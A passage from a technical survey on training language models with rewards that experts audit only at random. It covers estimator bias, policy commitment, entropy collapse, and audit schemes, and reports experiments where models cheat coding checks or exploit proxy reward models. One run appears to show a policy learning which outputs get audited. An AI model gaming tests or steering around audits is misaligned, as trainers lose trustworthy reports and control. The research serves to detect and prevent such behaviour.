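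The objection to Christiano's proposal is weaker here, because the trainer can see an output and its initial score before setting the probability p of an audit. The commenter's suggestion also works if it is modified so that the first correction keeps its full weight and the trainer then raises p for later outputs of the same kind. The proof still holds if the trainer divides each correction by that output's own p and always keeps p above zero.

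Choosing p to reduce variance may not be best for learning. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues prioritised groups in which few answers pass the weak test, because an uncaught cheat gets its largest advantage there. An earlier method favoured groups with many passes because this makes the estimate less noisy. When Li and colleagues allocated the audits of an unbiased group-level correction by pass count, the correction closed most of its gap to their biased scheme, although they tried this with only one random seed.

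*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the choice between weighting and sampling to hard prompts. Its objective is to maximize the average logarithm of the success rate s, which gives each prompt a weight of 1/s. A trainer can multiply the gradient by 1/s, generate more answers in proportion to 1/s, or split the factor and use 1/√s for each. But a larger weight cannot help a group of answers with no correct one, because its gradient is zero. Similarly, if no bad output in a batch is caught, there is no correction to multiply.

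One version of their method keeps generating answers until it has enough right and wrong ones, up to 32 per prompt, and then trains on four of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO scored 45.3% with groups of four and 47.3% with groups of 16. Each update with their method took 2.8 times as long as one with GRPO's groups of four. The comparison shows the value of sampling more on hard prompts, but it doesn't test giving those prompts larger weights instead.

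Xiong and colleagues needed only computing time for extra answers, because an automatic checker scored them all. When experts do the auditing, every extra draw that reduces a weight also takes expert time.

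## Settling on a behaviour before enough checks arrive

A policy can settle on the wrong behaviour even if every gradient is unbiased and no step clips or normalizes anything, because it learns from its own outputs. If the reward given without expert checks makes the bad output dominant before experts have caught it often enough, the policy rarely produces the good output, and the gradient that could restore the good output becomes very small.

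### A short trajectory

In this example, the one-parameter policy starts with a 50% chance of producing the bad output and trains on one output at a time, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline. Good outputs have a reward of 0, so they leave θ unchanged. If π is the current probability of the bad output, an unaudited bad output raises θ by 1 − π and an audited one lowers it by 199(1 − π). Averaged over the audit draw, a bad output lowers θ by 1 − π, the same as under a full audit.

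Suppose experts happen to audit every hundredth bad output:

| Bad outputs so far | θ | Probability of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10, none audited | 2.26 | 90.6% |
| 99, none audited | 4.58 | 99.0% |
| 100, the last one audited | 2.56 | 92.8% |
| 199 | 4.71 | 99.1% |
| 200, the last one audited | 2.93 | 94.9% |

If this continues, the policy eventually cycles between 96% and 99% bad outputs. Every step is proportional to 1 − π, the probability of the good output, which is highest just after a correction, when unaudited outputs start pushing the policy back, and lowest just before the next correction. The 99 small pushes can therefore cancel a correction that is 199 times as large per unit of gradient.

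Random audits eventually end the cycle, because two catches sometimes come close together. A second catch right after the first would lower θ from 2.56 to −11.7, and the policy would then produce the bad output about once in 130,000 attempts. But in 37% of runs, none of the first 100 bad outputs is audited.

By then, even full audits would correct the behaviour slowly. The average gradient is π(1 − π) times the difference in value, and π(1 − π) has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01. Returning to 50% bad outputs would take roughly 110 updates starting from 99% and roughly 1,000 starting from 99.9%.

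### How quickly an algorithm commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this tendency with a thought experiment. Suppose the policy happens to produce the same output a at every update. The committal rate is the largest α for which

tᵅ · (1 − πₜ(a))

stays bounded as the number of updates t grows. They prove that if the rate exceeds 1 for any inferior output, the algorithm is not certain to reach the best policy. The chance of producing only a from now on is the product of the probabilities πₜ(a). This product is zero if the other outputs' probabilities shrink like 1/t, but it stays positive if they shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

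The ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. In the trajectory above, the good output's probability after n unaudited bad outputs is about 1/n. The natural policy gradient commits much faster. It rescales each step according to how much the step changes the output distribution. For the one-parameter policy, it divides the step by π(1 − π), so each unaudited bad output raises θ by at least 1. After ten such outputs, the good output's probability is about one in 73,000, compared with one in 11 under the ordinary gradient.

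| Method | Exact gradients | Gradients from sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Reaches the best policy, with an error of order 1/t | Reaches the best policy |
| Natural gradient | Reaches it exponentially fast | May settle on any output |
| Gradient scaled to a fixed length | Reaches it exponentially fast | May settle on any output |

These results assume positive rewards without noise, so the failures come entirely from sampling outputs. The last row matters for ordinary training code because gradient norm clipping with a very low threshold also gives every step the same length.

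Mei and colleagues consider PPO related to the natural gradient and conclude that trainers who use such methods will inevitably need several random seeds. If 22% of runs failed independently, all three runs in a set of three would fail about 1% of the time. When audits are rare, however, the trainer also needs expert checks to identify the successful run, because a failed run would score higher on the unaudited reward.

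### Baselines with the same average gradient

The choice of baseline can determine whether a run fails. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy with the natural gradient on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, both actions have positive advantages, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action.

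To separate this effect from noise, Chung and colleagues then used three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0 and compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimizes the gradient's variance. These two baselines give the same average gradient and the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower one settled on the second-best. Even the minimum-variance baseline sometimes failed, and the paper proves that a baseline with higher variance can be certain to succeed in cases where the minimum-variance one is not.

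A baseline equal to the true average reward has the same problem under random audits. In the running example this average is −0.5, so between catches a bad output has an advantage of +1.5 and a good one +0.5, and whichever output the policy produces becomes more likely. Under a full audit, a bad output has an advantage of −0.5 and a good one +0.5, so every sample moves the policy in the right direction.

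*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's expected reward makes the sampled natural gradient converge to the best policy. According to the paper, the baseline helps by making updates less aggressive, since the variance remains unbounded. Noisy rewards can undo this benefit. In the audit example, 99 in 100 bad outputs have recorded rewards above the baseline.

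Another remedy is to draw the training outputs from a separate policy that keeps trying every action. Chung and colleagues show that the natural gradient then converges for any bounded baseline, provided that importance weights correct for the different sampling and no action's sampling probability falls as fast as 1/√t. A language model has too many possible outputs to try them all, but a trainer could draw some outputs from the reference policy. This helps only if the reference policy produces good outputs reasonably often, and even then the importance weights add noise.

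### Step sizes that restore convergence

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ordinary sampled gradient reaches the best action with a small constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate, if rewards are bounded and no two actions have the same average reward. Audited rewards are bounded, so the theorem covers the running example when p is fixed, and the one-parameter policy will almost surely end up on the good output.

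The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. In a simulation with four actions, all ten runs converged quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one run was still far from the best action after a million updates, and at 1,000, three were.

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, study the total reward lost along the way. For two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that the loss grows only logarithmically with time if the learning rate is slightly below the gap between the two average rewards. Above the gap, it can grow as a power of time. They ran 10,000 simulations with a gap of 0.1 and counted the runs that had done worse than random choice after 20,000 steps:

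| Learning rate | Runs worse than random choice |
|---|---|
| Half the gap | 0.06% |
| Equal to the gap | 0.5% |
| Twice the gap | 3.6% |
| Five times the gap | 15.5% |

The limit is much lower for audited rewards. The odds of the bad output are e^θ, and with a learning rate of η each bad output multiplies them on average by

0.99 · eᵃ + 0.01 · e^(−199a), where a = η(1 − π)

At η = 1 and π = 0.5, this factor is 1.63, so the odds of the bad output grow by 63% on average, even though θ falls by 0.5 on average. The average odds shrink at every value of π only if η is below about 0.008, or 0.0008 when p is 0.001. Under a full audit the factor is e⁻ᵃ, so the odds shrink at any learning rate. Baudry and colleagues also give a more general condition based on the average squared reward, which puts a safe limit on η at about 0.004 for the running example.

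More actions make the problem harder. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers two nearly equal good actions among many poor ones. As the policy abandons the poor actions, the two good ones gain probability, but noise can give nearly all of it to the slightly worse one. The policy then needs a very long time to switch. To avoid this, the learning rate must be of the order of the squared gap between the two, so halving the gap requires a quarter of the learning rate. This analysis uses a continuous-time approximation. For ordinary discrete updates, Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that a rate of this order is low enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

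Something similar could happen when a model can pass the tests with either an honest solution or a trick. Early training removes the many outputs that fail, and the model may largely settle on one of the two that pass before experts have caught the trick.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Researchers usually track commitment in language models by measuring entropy, the average of −log π over the next token. Entropy is zero when the model always chooses the same token. For the two-output policy, it falls from 0.69 at even odds to 0.056 when one output has a probability of 99%.

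In reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, entropy often drops early and keeps falling towards zero, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 within 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that models with a more severe collapse have less accurate confidence in their answers. When audits are rare, most bad outputs that pass the routine test would have positive advantages.

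Falling entropy does not show whether the policy is improving. A policy that produces the bad output 99% of the time has the same entropy as one that produces it 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily even under random rewards. They also describe training in which entropy and validation scores rose together, and they warn against treating lower entropy as a sign of better performance.

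One remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds β times the policy's entropy to the objective. For two outputs, this has the same effect as the earlier KL penalty towards a policy that produces each output half the time. With β = 0.2, the policy would produce the bad output 0.7% of the time under a full audit, but up to 99.3% of the time during a long stretch without audits. A larger β limits that rise but leaves more bad outputs under a full audit. Chung and colleagues likewise note that a policy with an entropy bonus may stay near the best policy but can't fully reach it.

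According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping the probability ratio at its lower limit raises entropy and clipping it at its upper limit reduces entropy. Trainers who want more entropy can therefore raise the upper limit, as *DAPO* does, or tighten the lower one. When audits are rare, raising the upper limit favours uncaught bad outputs, as described earlier, and tightening the lower one means that caught outputs lose less probability.

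Other methods act only on selected tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) describes KL-Cov, a method by Cui and colleagues that applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage, 0.02% of tokens in that paper's settings. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that this may over-penalize tokens that are useful for exploration. The penalty could also interfere with audits. The unlikely tokens in a caught output have a low log-probability and an extremely low advantage, so their covariance is very high and the penalty would hold back part of the expert's correction.

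The method in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* instead rescales the updates that raise and lower entropy so that they balance. It performed best of the methods compared on two base models and six mathematics benchmarks. An automatic check scored the answers, so these results don't show whether higher entropy would keep a policy from settling on a behaviour before rare expert verdicts arrive.

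### Losing rare correct outputs

Training may not reinforce every correct output, even when a perfect checker scores them all. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each proof. The trained model was more likely than the original to solve a theorem within 1 to 16 attempts, but less likely when both were given many more attempts, up to 512.

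He et al. then compared the probabilities of correct proofs before and after training. Proofs that had been likely usually became more likely, but the rarest correct proofs in each group almost never did. They point out that nothing in the GRPO objective favours likely proofs, and they suspect the optimizer is the cause.

Their remedy reduces the reward of a correct proof by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the proofs the model finds most likely. They also tried a second pass over each batch. By then, clipping has already removed many of the likely proofs from the gradient, so the rare ones count for more. The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved, with 32 attempts per theorem:

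| Version | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Bonus for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The last three versions also used a KL penalty five times as strong, but He and colleagues say the stronger penalty alone did not bring a substantial improvement. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of success within one or two attempts, and extra passes made training much slower.

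Rare audits would make it harder still to preserve such outputs. If 1% of outputs use a sound method that the cheap test rejects, and experts audit 1% of all outputs, they see the method on average once in 10,000 outputs. A bonus for unlikely outputs would not help until an expert had audited one that uses the method, because the bonus only applies to outputs that already earn a reward. It would also favour new tricks that pass the cheap test. The bonus would not bias the audits, since an output's rank depends on its probability and not on whether an expert has checked it.

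### Reward errors that help

An accurate reward is not always the one from which a policy learns fastest. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policies trained with exact gradients. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, the log-odds parameter of output y changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's average reward. A mediocre output that the policy already produces often can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent but rare one.

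Suppose the policy produces an excellent output worth 1 with probability 0.01, a mediocre one worth 0.5 with probability 0.49, and a worthless one with probability 0.5. The average reward is 0.255, and the mediocre output's parameter rises 16 times as fast as the excellent one's. If a faulty judge scores the mediocre output 0 instead, that output's parameter falls and only the excellent output's parameter rises. Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error, the policy can stall near a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time.

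This also applies to partial credit, which their experiments show can slow learning when the initial policy produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. For reward models trained on human preferences, they propose accuracy measures that count only the harmful errors. These measures usually predict the trained model's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy does, although the correlation can be weak.

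Random audits that give the same reward on average as a full audit also have the same objective, so they keep any tendency to stall near mediocre outputs. A trainer might speed up learning by deliberately underrating those outputs, but would need to know which outputs are mediocre and how likely the policy is to produce something better.

Errors can also be harmless. If an output's recorded reward is wrong but still below the policy's initial average, the output generally does not gain probability. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect at first. However, the threshold below which Shang and colleagues can treat an output's initial probability as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a trick that is too rare to matter in a short run may take over in a longer one if it is left unaudited.

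## Training procedures that keep the checked reward unbiased

A trainer can preserve most of the expectation argument by using steps that are linear in the recorded reward and setting any limits in the other steps so high that those limits rarely take effect. This usually requires generating more outputs per update and leaves less protection against a bad update.

### A nearly linear training loop

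RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the leave-one-out mean from each reward and does not divide by a standard deviation. If m is the mean of the whole group and m₋ᵢ is the mean without output i, then m = (rᵢ + (K − 1)m₋ᵢ)/K, and so

rᵢ − m = ((K − 1)/K) · (rᵢ − m₋ᵢ)

GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives the RLOO advantages multiplied by 7/8 in groups of eight, or by 1/2 in groups of two. A higher learning rate compensates for the smaller advantages if all groups are the same size.

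Nomand and colleagues show that the RLOO gradient is also an average over all pairs of outputs in the group, with each pair contributing

½ (rᵢ − rⱼ) · (∇ log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ | x))

In the running example's group of eight, a caught bad output is in seven pairs, each with a reward gap of about 200, so it also raises the advantages of the other seven outputs. The trainer can avoid this noise by using the mean cheap reward of the other outputs as the baseline. A catch then changes only the caught output's advantage, and the average gradient stays the same because this baseline also doesn't depend on the output being scored.

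The rest of the loop could look like this:

1. Sample from the policy's full distribution. Many trainers exclude the least likely tokens, and ∇ log π then no longer averages zero over the samples, so even a constant baseline shifts the gradient. Li and colleagues saw this in a diagnostic test. With sampling restricted to the top 95% of probability, every class of response had a large positive average score (+27 to +63) along the direction that makes cheating more likely. With full sampling the averages lay between −11 and +3. The cost is a few more garbled outputs.
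2. Divide rewards by a constant chosen before training, or leave them alone. The trainer then has to tune the learning rate for each task, and to rescale any KL coefficient by the same constant.
3. Put any reward cap above the largest possible recorded reward. If c and v lie between −1 and 1, that is 2/p − 1, or 199 at p = 0.01. Such a cap guards against software errors, but a mistaken expert verdict enters at full weight.
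4. Accumulate outputs until each update contains many catches.
5. Take one gradient step per batch, with the old probabilities recomputed by the training software, so that every probability ratio is 1. The trainer gives up the savings from reusing outputs.
6. Clip the gradient norm once, after accumulation, at a threshold that a normal batch with its corrections does not reach.
7. Use an optimizer whose memory is longer than the wait between catches. With Adam, the trainer can first run some updates at a learning rate of zero, so that the average of squared gradients already includes several catches when learning starts. These early audits cost expert time without improving the policy.

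The batch size needed in step 4 depends on the number of catches required. In the one-parameter example, the expert corrections in a batch with m expected catches have a relative standard deviation of about 1/√m. Half of the average correction cancels the push from the proxy reward, so the average gradient is half the average correction and its relative standard deviation is about 2/√m. Lowering that to 1/3 takes 36 expected catches. At a checking probability of p = 0.01, this means 7,200 outputs per update if half are bad, and 72,000 if 5% are. Li and colleagues used 256 outputs per training step.

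With 7,200 outputs, the gradient averages −0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so clipping at a threshold of 1 almost never changes it. Once Adam's running averages have settled, its divisor is only about 5% larger than under a full audit.

Those 7,200 outputs require 72 expert checks. Auditing 720 outputs at p = 0.1 would also take 72 checks and give about the same noise. A lower audit probability therefore doesn't save expert time for a given level of noise. It spreads the checks over more outputs, which is worthwhile if the trainer wants to cover more prompts or has to generate the outputs anyway.

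### Correcting advantages after normalization

A trainer who wants to keep dividing by the group's standard deviation can apply the audit correction afterwards. Li and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed in October 2026 for coding agents, where the expensive check is a project's full test suite. The trainer audits a whole group with probability q and computes its normalized advantages twice, once from the cheap rewards and once from the rewards after a full audit. With Z equal to 1 if the group is audited and 0 otherwise, output i gets the advantage

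Âᵢ = Aᵢ(cheap) + (Z/q) · (Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(cheap))

For a fixed batch, both sets of advantages are fixed and Z/q averages 1, so the average of Âᵢ is Aᵢ(full). The raw gradient is a sum of the advantages, weighted by coefficients that do not depend on the draw, so its average is the raw gradient of a full audit. The division does not break the proof because the code normalizes complete sets of rewards before applying the random factor.

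The method matches a full audit with normalized rewards, including the extra weight that normalization gives to very easy and very hard prompts. It does not recover the gradient of the average expert value.

In a group of four bad and four good outputs, the bad ones have an advantage of +0.94 under the unaudited rewards and −0.94 after a full audit. If the group is audited with probability q = 0.01, an audit gives each bad output a corrected advantage of 0.94 − 1.87/0.01 ≈ −186 and each good output +186. Normalizing these values again would shrink them to −0.94 and +0.94, and the bad outputs would then average +0.92 over the draws instead of −0.94. Li and colleagues therefore switch off the trainer's normalization. Subtracting the group mean again changes nothing, because the corrected advantages already add up to zero.

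Gradient clipping and Adam are applied afterwards and can distort the average gradient again. Suppose a batch has eight such groups and uses the one-parameter policy. In 92% of batches, no group is audited and the gradient is +0.47. With one audited group, it is about −11. Clipping the gradient at 1 changes its average from −0.47 to +0.35, so the average update again favours the bad output. Auditing whole groups makes this distortion worse than auditing outputs separately, because the same number of expert checks is spread over fewer batches.

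The audit probability q can differ between groups, as long as the trainer sets it before seeing any verdict. For a fixed number of checks, the total variance of the advantages is lowest when q is proportional to √(D/k), where k is the number of outputs to check in a group and D is the expected sum of the squared changes that an audit makes to the group's advantages. If all passing outputs in a group are cheats, a full audit with a low enough reward for cheating reverses every normalized advantage. The squares of those advantages add up to K − 1, where K is the group size, so D doesn't depend on k, and q should fall as 1/√k.

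Li and colleagues likewise used probabilities that fall with the number of passes, with a floor of 0.1. They chose the weights using 1,000 groups in which they had checked all 5,250 passing answers. The training run used only 1,498 checks, less than a third as many, so an expert-labelled version would need a way to set the probabilities with fewer checks.

### Correcting the gradient

Moya and colleagues keep the cheap reward and add a separate term to the gradient. They build it from the audit-weighted estimate ĥ described earlier, whose average is h, the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. With g as the gradient of the cheap reward, the correction is

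u = −λ · (ĥ − (g·ĥ/‖g‖²) · g)

and the policy moves along g + u. The subtraction inside the bracket removes the part of ĥ that points along g. For a small step, u then leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged. Since they assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, any probability that u takes away from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

Suppose a policy gives correct, cheating and failing answers with probability one third each and has a separate log-odds parameter for each. With the entries in that order, g is (1, 1, −2)/9 and h is (−1, 2, −1)/9. The bracket is then (−1, 1, 0)/6, so the correction lowers the cheating parameter, raises the correct one by the same amount and leaves the failing one unchanged. Following g alone would make cheating more likely, and the corrected update makes it less likely only if λ exceeds 2/3.

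| Update | Rate of change, correct | Rate of change, cheating |
|---|---|---|
| g alone | +2/54 | +2/54 |
| With the correction, λ = 1 | +5/54 | −1/54 |
| With −h instead, no projection | +4/54 | −2/54 |

The last row is the gradient of the probability of a correct answer, which training with a full audit and rewards of 1 and 0 would follow. Projection therefore changes the training target, even though the estimate ĥ is unbiased. Projection is meant to protect correct answers that share parameters with the cheats, since a large unprojected correction could suppress both.

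Only the rewards that need no audit determine g, so the projection doesn't depend on which samples are drawn for audit, and the correction for a given batch is right on average. But the trainer has to estimate g from samples, and any error in the estimate changes the pass rate in proportion to the size of the correction. A rare catch with a weight of 100 therefore also magnifies the error's effect. After Adam rescales the correction, it is generally no longer at right angles to g. Li and colleagues adapted the method by measuring the angle after AdamW's rescaling, but they note that the original guarantees don't carry over.

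### Comparing only the outputs that were checked

Some trainers may prefer to discard unaudited outputs and compare only the audited ones. The RLOO gradient is a sum over pairs of outputs, so the right weight for a pair is one over the probability that experts check both. If each output is audited independently with probability 1%, this weight is 10,000. Keeping the cheap rewards avoids such large weights, because every pair is then present and each correction is weighted only by 1/p, which is 100 in this example.

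Nomand and colleagues also face the pair problem. To save computing time, they have the model start 16 answers to each prompt but finish only some of them. They choose which to finish at random, giving higher probabilities to answers likely to provide a useful comparison. An unfinished answer has no reward and no complete ∇ log π, so they correct for the missing pairs by dividing each finished pair's contribution by the probability of finishing both answers. In training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, leaving out this correction lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 49.2% to 47.1%.

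They also tried dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the fixed number of pairs. This stops an unusual draw from inflating the update, but the result is generally biased. The squared error fell from 0.145 to 0.139 and the model scored 48.8%, so this bias did little harm. Capping the weights can do much more harm. With a cap of 50, a pair that should have a weight of 10,000 would keep only 0.5% of its contribution.

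### Low-pass budgeted audits

Li and colleagues also designed a scheme that accepts bias in return for less noise. Their low-pass budgeted audits work as follows:

1. Count the outputs in each group that pass the cheap test, and sort the groups from fewest passes to most. Leave out groups with none.
2. Set a budget equal to a fixed share of all passes in the batch.
3. Audit whole groups in this order while they fit the budget. Audit the first group that does not fit with probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.
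4. Give every caught cheat the reward 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b the reward for a well-formed failure. Do not divide by the audit probability.

The order follows from how GRPO computes advantages. When k of K outputs pass, each of them has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk))

When pass/fail rewards are normalized by the group's mean and sample standard deviation, a passing response in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. An expert check therefore removes the most reinforcement in a group with few passes.

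The penalty 2b − a is as far below b as a is above it. If every pass in a group is a cheat and all other outputs have reward b, the penalty exactly reverses each advantage. Giving caught cheats the ordinary failure reward b would instead make all the group's rewards equal, which would remove the push towards cheating but not create one against it. Auditing the whole group also prevents one cheat's penalty from raising the advantage of an uncaught cheat.

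In one example, five groups of eight have 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 passes, all of them cheats. A budget of 28% lets the trainer audit an average of 5.6 of the 20 passes. The trainer audits the first two groups, audits the third with probability 2.6/3, and never audits the last two. The table gives the sum of all the cheats' advantages, divided by eight. A negative number means the update discourages cheating.

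| Audits | Expected checks | Cheating total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.57 |
| Each group with probability 0.28, same penalty | 5.6 | +0.69 |
| Fewest passes first | 5.6 | −0.64 |
| Fewest passes first, 10% budget | 2 | +0.55 |
| Full audit | 20 | −1.57 |

Li and colleagues prove that this order gives the lowest expected total among schemes that audit whole groups, choose those groups only by their number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that the value of a check does not rise with the number of passes. In real groups, which mix cheats with correct answers, the order was optimal in 123 of 144 comparisons and very close to optimal in the rest.

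The scheme deliberately breaks the expectation argument, because groups with many passes may have no chance of an audit. A trick that works on nearly every attempt would appear mainly in those groups and could escape detection. The scheme also needs a fairly large budget. With the 10% budget in the table, the update already favours cheating, and at 1% the audits would have little effect. Li and colleagues therefore tried multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, enough to match the full audit's total on a labelled sample. The example would need the same factor. This restores the total change but leaves the groups with many passes uncorrected.

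### Testing the loop by redrawing audits

A trainer can measure the distortion directly on a batch in which experts, or a strong automatic check, have labelled every output.

1. Save the complete training state, including the optimizer's averages, any running reward statistics and the KL coefficient.
2. Run the batch through the code with a full audit, and record the rewards, the advantages, the gradient before and after clipping, and the parameter step.
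3. Restore the state, draw random audits from the labels, and record the same quantities. Repeat this many times.
4. Average each quantity over the draws and compare it with the full-audit value.

The first stage where the two differ by more than chance is where the distortion begins. For the one-parameter policy with half the outputs bad, p = 0.01, no baseline and a new Adam optimizer, the results would be:

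| Stage | Full audit | Random audits, 64 outputs | Random audits, 7,200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of a bad output | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient before clipping | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient after clipping at 1 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| First Adam step, in learning rates | −1 | +0.45 | −1.00 |

With 64 outputs, a trainer who looked only at the rewards and the raw gradient would find nothing wrong.

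The number of redraws needed depends on how noisy the gradient is. With a batch of 64, its standard deviation over the audit draws is 0.88, so detecting a 10% error in the average takes about 5,000 redraws. Nomand and colleagues ran a similar check of their method with 50,000 redraws on a fixed set of answers. The average estimate was off by 0.0019, close to the error expected from chance alone, which is about √(0.145/50,000) = 0.0017. When answers were selected without the correction, the average was off by 0.0227, far more than chance would produce, although the squared error was only about a third of the corrected method's.

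Redraws need little computing because only the advantages change, so the trainer can reuse the outputs and their ∇ log π. The trainer can calculate the length of any redrawn gradient from the inner products between the outputs' gradients, without rebuilding the redrawn gradient. Adam treats each parameter separately, so the trainer can follow a random sample of parameters for that stage.

Testing Adam takes more than one step because its divisor depends on earlier catches. The trainer can hold the policy fixed, feed the optimizer several hundred redrawn batches in a row, and add up the steps it would have taken. Repeating the test at later checkpoints is also useful, because a trick that was common early in training may have become so rare that few updates contain a catch.

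## Training experiments with randomly checked rewards

Redrawing audits on a saved batch measures the error in one update, but not what a policy learns over hundreds of updates. A few studies have trained language models on randomly audited rewards. All used small models and replaced the expert with an automatic check or a stronger reward model.

### Rare large fines and frequent small ones

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme from the economics of tax evasion, in which an audit replaces the proxy reward with a better one and adds a fine. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open 1.7-billion-parameter model, to answer general user requests. A reward model of the same size supplied the proxy reward, and the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models served as the true reward.

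Let z be the cheap reward and ρ the amount by which it exceeds the true one. An audited output receives

(z − ρ) − F · max(0, ρ − τ)

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that about 10% of outputs exceeded before reinforcement learning. The researchers held p × F at 1, so F was 50 at an audit probability of 2%, 20 at 5% and 5 at 20%. Each run lasted 600 steps of 512 outputs and used RLOO. Two AI judges then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's answers:

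| Audit probability | F | Checks per run (approx.) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.666 |
| 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 |
| 5% | 0 | 15,400 | 0.680 |
| 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 |
| 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 |
| 100% | 0 | 307,200 | 0.757 |

The last row averages two seeds, and the other rows average three. A line fitted to the three conditions with fines rises by 0.039 per tenfold increase in audit probability, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. Almost all of the rise occurs between 2% and 5%, and results varied most across seeds at 5%, so the shape of the relationship is uncertain.

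Noise is one likely reason the rare fines did so little. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% and −1.3 with none. At 2%, the trainer checks about ten outputs per step, and early in training only about one of those exceeds the tolerance, so a few fined outputs dominate each update. The fines still made the model exploit the proxy reward less. The share of the gain in proxy reward with no matching gain in true reward fell from 41% without audits to 20% with 2% audits, but the judges hardly preferred the model's answers.

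The comparison has a confound, because more frequent audits also bring more of the true reward into training. The average reward of an output is

z − pρ − max(0, ρ − τ)

Raising p from 2% to 20% lowers the average reward of an overrated output by 0.18ρ, so the reward becomes more accurate as well as less noisy.

The run with 5% audits and no fines, meant to measure the effect of the extra true reward alone, gained 0.014 over no audits, while 5% audits with fines gained 0.043. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from deterrence rather than the extra true reward. This is reasonable at 5%, but they ran no control without fines at 20%, so it doesn't settle the comparison between 2% and 20%. Replacing rewards without fines gained 0.014 at 5% and 0.091 at 100%. At 20%, it might account for much of the 0.042 difference between 2% and 20% audits.

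The design also holds the expected fine constant while the number of checks varies. Per thousand checks, the win rate rose by about 0.001 with 2% audits, 0.003 with 5% and 0.0008 with 20%. A trainer who can run only a limited number of checks would therefore not necessarily choose the highest audit probability.

In another condition, the trainer audited an output whenever two low-compute reward models disagreed about it by more than a threshold. The policy reached a win rate of 0.731, but its drift raised the audit rate from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Outputs just below the threshold also became 3.7% more common than a smooth curve would predict. The difference from random audits was 3.6 points, with an interval that just includes zero. If the effect is real, the policy had begun to learn which outputs would be checked, which independent random audits prevent.

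### Scaled and unscaled audits in two coding tasks

Li and colleagues compared several audit schemes in two environments. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown-Code. Every run started from a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its outputs by passing the basic check without solving the task. Each run lasted 40 steps of 256 outputs and used AdamW with a gradient norm limit of 1.

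In the LeetCode experiments, the trainer could check a third of the passing answers. Auditing single answers at random without scaling failed to prevent cheating in all three seeds, and 46% to 56% of outputs in the last ten steps were cheats. Random audits of whole groups did little better, with 36% to 52% cheats, compared with 53% when there were no audits. The reward was 3.5 for a passing answer, 0.5 for a failed one and −2.5 for a caught cheat. With a third of cheats caught, the average reward for cheating was still about 1.5, three times the reward for failing. Low-pass audits, which check the groups with the fewest passing answers first, used the same penalty and cut cheating to at most 0.16%.

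The Countdown-Code runs include scaled corrections. The table shows the first seed of each scheme, with both rates from the last ten steps. The target was to check 28% of the passing answers in every scheme except the full audit.

| Scheme | Cheating | Correct | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups, unscaled | 50.12% | 40.39% | 2,368 |
| Scaled per answer, divided by standard deviation | 19.06% | 42.54% | 1,832 |
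| Scaled per answer, not divided | 0.82% | 38.71% | 1,341 |
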